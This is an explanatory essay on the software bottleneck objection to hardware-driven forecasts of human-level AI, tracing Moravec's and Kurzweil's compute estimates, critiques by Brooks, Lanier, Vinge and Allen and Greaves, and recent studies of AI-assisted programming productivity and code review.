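# The software bottleneck objection to hardware-driven AI forecasts

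## What did the hardware forecasts claim, and what does the objection deny?

The software bottleneck objection holds that the date of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) depends on programs, not processing speed. It targets forecasts, most of them from the 1990s and 2000s, that date human-level AI from the progress of computer hardware. A forecaster first estimates brain-equivalent compute, the number of operations per second that a computer needs to do what a human brain does. The forecaster then projects the falling price of computing forward to find the year when that much compute becomes affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known forecasts of this kind. Critics could accept that computers would keep getting faster and still object that people with a fast enough machine would not necessarily know what program to run on it.

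### Moravec's estimate

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work, so Moravec could use it to estimate how many computer instructions match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

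About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions to make one comparable detection. So the retina's work comes to

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

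or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the usual measure of speed at the time). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of its tissue computes at the same rate, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. AI researchers now count floating-point operations, or FLOP, instead of instructions. The two units are not identical, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties here.

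Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS assumes that someone already has very efficient programs, which reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together instead of imitating each cell. Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, that speed allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec acknowledged is probably too few to simulate a real one. A program one-tenth as efficient would need a machine ten times as fast.

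Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-even match fitted the estimate. This is weak support, because the only basis for setting Kasparov's share at a thirtieth is the estimate itself.

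To estimate the date, Moravec asked when such a machine would cost about $1,000, because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only when it costs less than the person. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1998 an AI or robotics program typically ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 more doublings, which is about 18 years if capacity doubles every year and 26 years if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec expected cheap machines to have this capacity in the 2020s.

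Large errors in the brain estimate change a forecast of this type surprisingly little. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his figure had risen from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s to 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s and then to 10<sup>14</sup>, the last step because he began to compare the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, got an upper figure of about 10<sup>17</sup> by counting the signals that cross every synapse (the junctions between neurons) and allowing five bits for each. That is a thousand times Moravec's last figure, but a thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, so at the rates of the 1990s it moves the date by ten to fifteen years.

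The argument depends much more on the idea that slow computers had held AI back. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of Moravec's book from the same year, opens with the thesis that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence came partly from computer vision, where a program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He also explained AI's slow progress in its first decades by the machines researchers used. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank as prices fell, so the machines they could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across country. The correlation is real, but it does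 not by itself separate the effect of speed from the effect of the ideas people had in the same years.

Moravec expected a delay between the hardware going on sale and machines matching people at everything. In the 1998 paper, he compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks. He predicted that the flood would take another half century to reach the highest peaks. In a magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

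In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) forecast that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, meaning their intelligence would be indistinguishable from a person's.

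### What counts as software

When most people first encountered these forecasts, "software" meant instructions written by a programmer. With deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, the word can mean two different things, and much of the argument about the objection depends on which one a speaker means.

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long calculations built from simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a separate number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The multipliers are the network's parameters. With random parameters, the network outputs nonsense. To train it, a short program feeds it an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer. The program then uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced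 the error, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. It then repeats the process with the next example.

*microgpt*, a 200-line Python program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a tiny relative of the networks behind chatbots to predict the next letter in a list of 32,000 names. The network has 4,192 parameters and chooses among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct symbol, so guessing evenly among the symbols gives an error of ln 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the error is about 2.37, which is as uncertain as an even choice among eleven symbols. The network learned which letters tend to follow which during training, and that knowledge is stored in its parameters rather than written into the code. Karpathy describes the 200 lines as the full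 algorithmic content of such a system and says "everything else is just efficiency."

Efficiency covers a lot, of course, but Karpathy's larger teaching project, nanochat, shows where the growth goes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) puts it at around 8,000 lines of code, which turn about $100 of rented computer time into a chatbot that can just about hold a conversation. The chatbot has about 561 million parameters. Compared with *microgpt*, the code is about 40 times longer and the parameters are more than 130,000 times as numerous. (The code count flatters nanochat a little, because it relies on PyTorch, a library of ready-made routines, and *microgpt* uses no libraries at all.)

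People or AI systems write the training program, which can be short. The learned parameters hold most of what the finished system can do. People's knowledge gets into those parameters through the training data, without a programmer putting it there. By default, nanochat trains on about 24 gigabytes of text.

The split was visible before deep learning. According to Moravec's 1998 paper, programs for reading print used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Robot programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes, he wrote, and "most of their content is learned from example". He expected large computers at the factory to do the training and each robot to get a copy of the result. On this view, faster computers help produce the learned part of a program as well as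 run the finished program.

### Five claims under one name

At least five different claims go by the name of the software bottleneck:

1. Speed supplies no program. A computer can be as fast as a brain and have nothing intelligent to run.
2. People write software too slowly. Their output does not keep up with the machines.
3. The program requires a science of the mind, and nobody can hurry that science.
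4. The program needs a specific structure, and general learning will not produce it.
5. An idea is missing, and nobody can forecast when someone will have it.

Faster hardware does not supply the program to run on it, and the forecasters agreed. In *The Singularity*, a talk from around 2001, Kurzweil said that without the software, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's doctoral adviser, went further. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If he was right, brain-equivalent compute was never the constraint, and a date derived from it has no bearing on AI.

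But the bare truth about speed does not get anyone to McCarthy's position. Human-level AI needs both hardware and software, so it arrives at the later of two dates:

T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>software</sub>).

Faster hardware does not supply a program, so the software has its own arrival date. That date could still fall before the hardware date, in which case the hardware forecast is right. The objection has force only if there is some reason to think the software will come later, and the other four claims are meant to provide one. The two dates may also be linked. If researchers find good programs partly by running experiments, cheaper computing brings the software date forward as well, a matter that Moravec debated with the economist Robin Hanson.

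A hardware forecast can also allow for software that arrives late. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the hardware trend, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". In that case, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Vinge treated the hardware date as the earliest plausible one and left a wide margin after it. Because he had already allowed for a software delay, a critic of this kind of forecast has to show that the delay will be long.

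The complaint about slow programmers predicts a long delay, and it is the easiest of the five to tie to the older meaning of software. It assumes that a human-level program is an enormous text and that people have to write most of it. If most of the content turns out to be learned parameters, the speed at which people write and debug code will matter much less. The other claims would still stand, because writing correct code quickly does not help a team that does not know what code to write.

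McCarthy gave the clearest reason why AI would need a science of the mind. He held that programs have just those abilities whose mechanisms their designers "understand well enough to put in programs". If that is so, AI can advance only as fast as the understanding of intelligence, and Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later argued that such understanding gets harder the further it goes, which they called the complexity brake. Kurzweil agreed that understanding was necessary but expected brain science to improve exponentially. As AI Impacts points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he never measured that improvement in years or compared it with the hardware trend, so his argument leaves open whether the software would be ready in time. McCarthy's premise is also the one that training most calls into question, because it fails if a training program can produce abilities whose workings its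 designers do not understand.

The claim that AI requires a particular structure is separate from the claim that it requires scientific understanding. The structural claim is that a mind has particular built-in parts or assumptions that a general learning method will not find, however much data and compute it gets. This could be true even if the claim about science is false, because people might find the right structure by trial and error, as evolution did. It could also be false while an idea is still missing, for instance if general learning is enough but nobody has yet found the right rule for it.

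McCarthy also stated the claim about a missing idea, writing that most AI researchers believe new fundamental ideas are necessary and "therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved". Moravec remembered a more optimistic version from the 1970s, in which the field was short of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Slow programmers and a slow science are reasons to expect human-level AI late, but a missing idea is only a reason to stop forecasting, because the idea might come next year. Someone who holds this view consistently has no more grounds to predict "not for a century" than Moravec had to predict the 2020s.

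In his 1998 paper, Bostrom answered some of these claims and conceded others. He set aside the approach of writing a mind out by hand, as in CYC, a database into which a team had been entering facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. He proposed to copy the brain's methods instead. Apart from hardware, that takes the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial network and a rich supply of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could provide. On his account, this required some scientific progress, but only a modest amount. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the rules and the initial structure by about 2012. By this he meant the basic principles, not a complete understanding of the brain.

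The initial structure worried Bostrom more. His plan would be unexpectedly hard to carry out if each mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring. He thought the evidence was against this. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one region can take over another's work, genes probably don't fix each region's job in detail, though Bostrom allowed that a few regions, which are more primitive, are not interchangeable. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out the case for an early date, not his overall opinion, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

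He also doubted backpropagation, the learning rule used in Karpathy's 200 lines. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to rules closer to the brain's.

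## Can programmers keep up with faster machines?

The complaint that people write software too slowly is older than the hardware forecasts. According to The American Scholar's *The Software Wars*, the NATO Science Committee convened scientists, industry leaders and programmers in 1968 after reports of unusable systems, cost overruns and cancelled projects. The meeting gave software engineering its name. Decades later, an IBM consulting group's survey of 24 companies found that 55% had built systems that went over budget, 68% had built systems that ran late, and 88% of the finished systems needed a redesign. Meanwhile, processors had kept getting faster on a fairly regular schedule. Given this record, anyone who expected human-level AI to be a very large program could doubt that the program would be ready when the hardware was.

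### Brooks on essential difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, first published in 1986, Frederick Brooks (1987) explained why he expected no single invention to let programmers keep up with faster machines. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day. Early programmers had to think about registers and disk channels as well as the problem they wanted to solve, and they waited so long for each result that they lost track of what they were doing. Better languages and interactive computers removed much of that burden.

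Essential difficulties lie in the design itself, meaning the data, the algorithms and how they fit together. Programmers merge identical parts into one reusable routine, so a bigger program has more different parts, and its complexity grows faster than its size. The program also has to fit other people's systems, whose rules are often arbitrary, and it has to keep changing as its users ask for more. Nobody can draw all of it in one picture. Brooks thought specifying, designing and testing this structure was the hard part of the job, and writing it in a programming language was comparatively easy.

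This puts a ceiling on what any tool can do. If a tool removes a share *a* of the work and leaves the rest as it was, output per person rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*).

A tenfold gain therefore needs *a* = 0.9. Brooks used this reasoning against object-oriented programming, which many people had high hopes for. It could make programmers ten times as productive only if nine-tenths of their design work was needless detail, and he doubted that. He credited the biggest past advance, high-level languages, with a gain of at least fivefold, but expected less from later tools because less accidental difficulty remained. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, and that programmers could never expect "twofold gains every two years". Hardware performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which is a doubling every 18 months.

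Brooks did not expect faster machines to help much either, because thinking already took up most of a programmer's day. He had equally low expectations of AI as a programming tool, since the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

Brooks was writing about ordinary software, and he thought many small innovations together could bring a tenfold gain. His argument applies to human-level AI only if people must write most of an enormous program. One of his own remarks suggests an alternative. He wrote that the secret of the brain's complexity is that it is "grown, not built", and he urged programmers to grow their systems by getting a bare skeleton to run and then adding to it. He meant growth by hand, but deep learning systems develop much of their complexity through training.

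The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995, in *A Plea for Lean Software*, that programmers were wasting the speed they already had. As sicpers.info's *Episode 56* recounts, Wirth compared a 1970s text editor of about 8 kilobytes with a 1990s one of 800 kilobytes that could do no more. He credited Martin Reiser with the rule that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. If so, a count of instructions per second overstates how much more useful computers have become. But Wirth believed that disciplined methods could reverse the bloat. Developers who badly needed the speed could get it back, so his complaint gives little reason to think that an AI program would arrive late.

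### Lanier's case against the forecasts

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier directed these complaints at Moravec and Kurzweil. He accepted the hardware trend and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but he denied that software would improve to match. He granted that speech recognition and translation had got better, but argued that the core techniques of programming had not kept up, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science".

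His argument starts from what he called brittleness, that "Software breaks before it bends". A single wrong instruction can stop a program a million lines long. That makes old code dangerous to change, so people leave it in place and build on top of it. As the program grows, this legacy code comes to dominate it, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes.

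Many computing jobs take much more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. Suppose a job's running time grows with the square of the amount of data. If a machine becomes twice as fast and its owner gives it twice as much data, the job takes 2² / 2 = 2 times as long. After ten such rounds, the machine is 1,024 times as fast and the job takes 1,024 times as long. Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. It took an hour in about 1990 but had to run overnight in 2000, on a laptop that was better in every respect.

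The example is weaker evidence of a software bottleneck than it looks. Lanier explained that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry their data, which is a mismatch between two pieces of hardware. The slower index also presumably covered far more files. The example does count against measuring a computer by its processor alone, as Moravec did when he counted MIPS.

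Lanier then argued that faster hardware makes programmers worse. Planning ahead to spare later programmers trouble takes time and money, but rapid hardware improvement pushes companies to revise their software quickly, so programmers take shortcuts that make the code more brittle. He saw no evidence that better hardware could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether the problems come from people's mistakes or are inherent in software. If the forecasts had any credibility at all, he said, this was the most important question about the future of mankind.

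He also considered whether software that people do not have to write could remove the bottleneck. Researchers had spent over a decade trying to evolve programs by random variation and selection. He found the results fascinating but thought they had not improved software in general. He was no more hopeful that a neural network would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system. In every example he knew, a layer of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. For example, germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

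John Holland, a pioneer of those evolutionary methods, seems to have been cautious too. He spoke at a Stanford symposium in April 2000, where Moravec and Kurzweil also appeared. According to an audience member's report, the Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Holland thought AI had in some ways reached an impasse and was waiting for the next breakthrough. This is thin evidence, because the writer paraphrases Holland and admits to inferring some of his views from his demeanour. Holland's reported complaint also differs from Lanier's, since it concerns a missing idea rather than slow or clumsy coding.

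Vinge, who had himself predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, put the pessimistic case as a formula. In a talk on how his prediction might fail, Vinge (2005) suggested that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, *E*, might grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, *H*:

*E* = *k* log *H*.

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware speed adds the same fixed amount to *E*, so exponential progress in hardware gives only linear progress in software. Going from a million operations per second to a trillion, a millionfold increase, would double *E*. Vinge offered the rule as a "maybe", in the spirit of Murphy's Law, and gave no data for it. Even if the rule is true, human-level AI would still be possible, because a quantity that grows linearly eventually passes any fixed level. It would arrive later, but nobody could say how much later without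 knowing how much "effectiveness" a human mind has.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined such a failure, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, software engineers still write the software, and projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop wanting faster computers because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before reaching a physical limit. Vinge still thought this less likely than the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In his scenario, unlike in Lanier's argument, the hardware trend itself depends on software good enough to make people want the hardware.

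### Kurzweil's estimate of programmers' productivity

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Lanier was generalising from an engineer's frustrations. He said that software already landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care with very few breakdowns. Programs responded slowly, he argued, because users kept demanding more functions, and he challenged anyone who thought old software was better to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He added that a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2001.

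He also gave numbers for programming itself. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years and that the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over 24 years, that comes to

software productivity: 2<sup>24/6</sup> = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16

processor price-performance: 2<sup>24/1</sup> = 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216

So programmers become 16 times as productive while processors deliver about 17 million times as much performance for their price, and the gap widens about a millionfold.

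Kurzweil based the six-year doubling time on his own experience. He recalled that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months work that 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people a year or more. If that means 12 people for 12 months against three and a half people for four months, the gain is about tenfold, whereas doubling every six years gives 18-fold over 25 years. His recollection is vague enough to fit either figure. Doubling every six years is a little over threefold per decade, which is compatible with what Brooks had said, so Kurzweil and the sceptics hardly disagreed about how fast ordinary programming was improving.

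He had therefore conceded that programmers do not keep up with hardware. Whether that damages his forecast depends on how much code people have to write. The program for a human-level mind does not have to get bigger each time processors improve. Suppose, for illustration, that writing it in 2001 would have taken a million person-years. A 16-fold gain in productivity would reduce that to 62,500 person-years by 2025, or 6,250 people working for a decade, which a rich government could afford. A job a thousand times larger would still be hopeless. Nobody knew how large the job was, so the gap between the two growth rates was not enough to determine the date.

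Kurzweil's better reply was that people would not write most of the software. He worked on pattern recognition, where the usual methods were "self-organizing" ones such as neural networks. The designer of such a system sets up a process, and the behaviour that emerges is often too complex for the designer to predict. Kurzweil argued that these methods allow complexity without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic, and he cited the small size of the human genome as a sign that a short design can produce a brain. He didn't think this was an easy shortcut, and he counted on brain research to supply many of the methods. His forecast also already included a software delay, since he expected the software around 2030, ten years after the hardware.

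### Abilities that nobody coded

Deep learning supports the reply about self-organising methods. Nobody writes rules for how a chatbot like nanochat should tell a question from a joke, because training sets the parameters that handle both. Developers use extra computing power for more training and larger networks without needing proportionally more programmers, so the widening gap implied by Kurzweil's figures does much less harm than it would if people had to code each ability.

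Neural networks are evidence against Lanier's claim that fast-changing layers cannot change very much. A network's parameters are such a layer, and training changes them enough that a network that once produced nonsense can hold a conversation. The layers underneath, such as the operating system, did stay much the same, but they turned out not to need rewriting.

Trained networks are also much less brittle than the code around them. Each unit's output depends on a sum of many terms, so a small error in one parameter changes the sum only by that error times one input. Developers use this tolerance when they round a finished network's parameters to fewer digits to save memory, which usually lowers quality only slightly. By contrast, a wrong character in the training program may stop it from running. Lanier complained that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics",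 but this complaint applies less to trained networks because they are statistical.

Neural networks have their own reliability problem, though. When a conventional program crashes, engineers at least know that something is wrong, and often where. A network can give a false answer as fluently as a true one, and there is no faulty line of code for engineers to correct.

Lanier's point about running times holds up better. The computation needed to train a neural network is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times as much. Lanier took growth this steep as a sign that faster processors would not deliver much. But it is one reason neural network developers needed much faster hardware, which supports the forecasters' case more than his.

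### What changes when AI writes the code

The training program, the systems that feed it data and the products built on the finished network still consist of a great deal of code. Brooks expected AI to help programmers only a little, and by 2026 researchers could test this prediction.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company counted merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also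 grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the higher count did not come from making pull requests smaller.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

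Most of the benefit went to new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the collections of files that make up a project) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Lanier's argument about legacy code would predict this pattern, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an extreme case of new code, a product built from an empty repository, where nothing had to fit code that people had written before. Three engineers directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, producing around a million lines of code.

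Even so, AI has made it much easier to replace old code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner supervised AI agents that translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.) Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the first translation took about two days, with two critical reviews of every change, and left about 1,600 compiler errors for the agents to fix. By July the new version seemed to be running in Anthropic's own coding product, where Willison (2026) found the Rust version's file names inside the installed program. The engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, concluded from the port that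 programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not.

However, a rewrite is an unusually favourable job for agents because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun also had a large set of tests that the agents could use to check their work. In Brooks's terms, most of the essential difficulty had already been resolved, and the agents removed a great deal of accidental difficulty. Passing the tests did not settle every question about the new code. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, reports that it passed 99.8% of the existing tests but contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, passages where Rust's compiler does not fully enforce its usual protection against memory errors.

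*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows a clear gap between writing code and finishing software. The study used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to match developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three. The last column shows how many years each gain would have taken at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years.

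| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple | Years at Kurzweil's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 25 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 12 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 9 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 2 |

AI tools delivered about a quarter of a century of progress at once when measured in lines of code, but about two years' worth when measured in releases, which are closer to what Kurzweil meant by productivity. The 1.3-fold increase in releases comes from a 10% gain with autocomplete and a further 20% with agents that work alongside a developer. It leaves out the newest tools, agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly.

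Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This is a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that more of the first is little use without more of the second. A simplified, single-stage version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives an output of

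*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *H* stays at 1 and *X* grows without limit, the first term vanishes and *Y* approaches 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.26, so even unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any positive weight on human effort limits output in this way. This is Brooks's argument with an estimate from data in place of his guess about how programmers spend their time.

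More software does not necessarily mean more use of it, either. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were being released overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

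Review is the human stage under the most obvious strain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend across 224 organisations. Human reviewers checked AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Between early 2024, when AI agents were not yet in use, and June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that used AI and to 46% for the rest.

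So far there is little sign that thinner review has done damage. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not slower problems, such as code that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to change next year. If AI reviewers prove good enough, the human limit in Demirer and colleagues' model also loosens, because the model's elasticity describes the tools and habits of 2022 to 2026.

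Spending at the company is also evidence against Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, a scenario in which demand for computing falls because nobody can write software worth running. At the company, writing software has itself become a large use of computing. AI tools wrote about 90% of its pull requests by the end of the study, and its spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

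Faster coding does not solve the problem of making software reliable. Brooks wrote that proving programs correct took so much work that people had done it for only a few substantial programs. He pointed out that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. Training a network doesn't avoid that difficulty. The measure of error that training reduces takes the place of a specification, and someone still has to choose a measure that captures what people want from the system.

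## Must we understand the brain before we can match it?

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought AI researchers didn't know what program to write, in which case coding faster would not help them. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, funded research in neuroscience and AI, and Greaves worked on some of the AI projects. Their October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, disputed Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They accepted that this might happen one day but expected the software to take much longer.

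### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays the essay out as a series of premises, which amount to this:

1. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware.
2. People can get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. They will not understand the brain well enough by 2045, because brain science advances irregularly and each level of detail is more complicated than the last.
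4. They will not have copied a brain by then, because a scan shows how the parts are arranged and a working copy also requires knowing how the parts behave.
5. They will not have built an equivalent from scratch, because AI research is far from that goal, is not speeding up exponentially and meets the same growing complexity.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

*Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake, the idea that understanding a natural system more deeply requires "more and more specialized knowledge" and forces scientists to keep expanding their theories. The brain was their main example. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

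Suppose, for illustration, that the first level of detail takes five years to understand and each further level takes twice as long as the one before. Then *n* levels take

5 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) years,

which is 15 years for two levels, 75 for four and 315 for six. The date depends almost entirely on how many levels an AI designer needs. Allen and Greaves did not estimate that number, or how much harder each level gets. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint, that slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that researchers will miss a particular date.

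The essay argues against copying a brain by comparing the task to copying a bird. An engineer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would still not know how the parts work together in flight. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, and that scanners would come to record the brain's activity as well as its structure. His example, functional magnetic resonance imaging, is much too coarse for a copy because it tracks blood flow through patches of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, though he was counting on future machines.

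The essay relies most on an assumption when it discusses building the software from scratch. Allen and Greaves wrote that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", in a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). If so, the three routes amount to one, because each needs the science first. The assumption repeats McCarthy's premise that programs have only the abilities whose mechanisms their designers understand.

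Allen and Greaves based this claim on AI's record up to 2011. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in another game, and the best medical programs could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. They also noticed that children learn about the world in general before they specialise, while AI researchers usually built narrow expert systems and hoped to combine them into something general. This shrewd observation doesn't depend on the complexity brake, because researchers could start with general learning without knowing how a child's brain does it.

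### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. On software, he cited a large speed-up in the algorithms for one kind of optimisation problem, but most of his case concerned the brain.

Kurzweil argued, using the pancreas as an example, that a system's function can be much simpler than its parts. A detailed model of a single islet cell, which releases insulin, would have to include a great deal of biochemistry. A model of what the whole pancreas does, regulating insulin and digestive enzymes, is considerably simpler, and an engineer building an artificial pancreas needs only that model. In the same way, Kurzweil thought, researchers could extract the brain's methods for processing information without modeling most of its chemistry.

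He also inferred that much of the brain's circuitry repeats, because the brain has around 100 trillion connections, far more than the genome could specify one by one. He estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about a billion pattern-recognising units. If these units share a design, a scientist who understands one has made a start on understanding the rest.

The pancreas example shows that studying an organ more closely does not always help an engineer build a working substitute. But people already knew what the pancreas was for, and they could test a substitute by measuring a patient's blood sugar. Nobody had a comparably short description of what the cortex does, so Kurzweil's method of abstraction still required someone to find out which details mattered.

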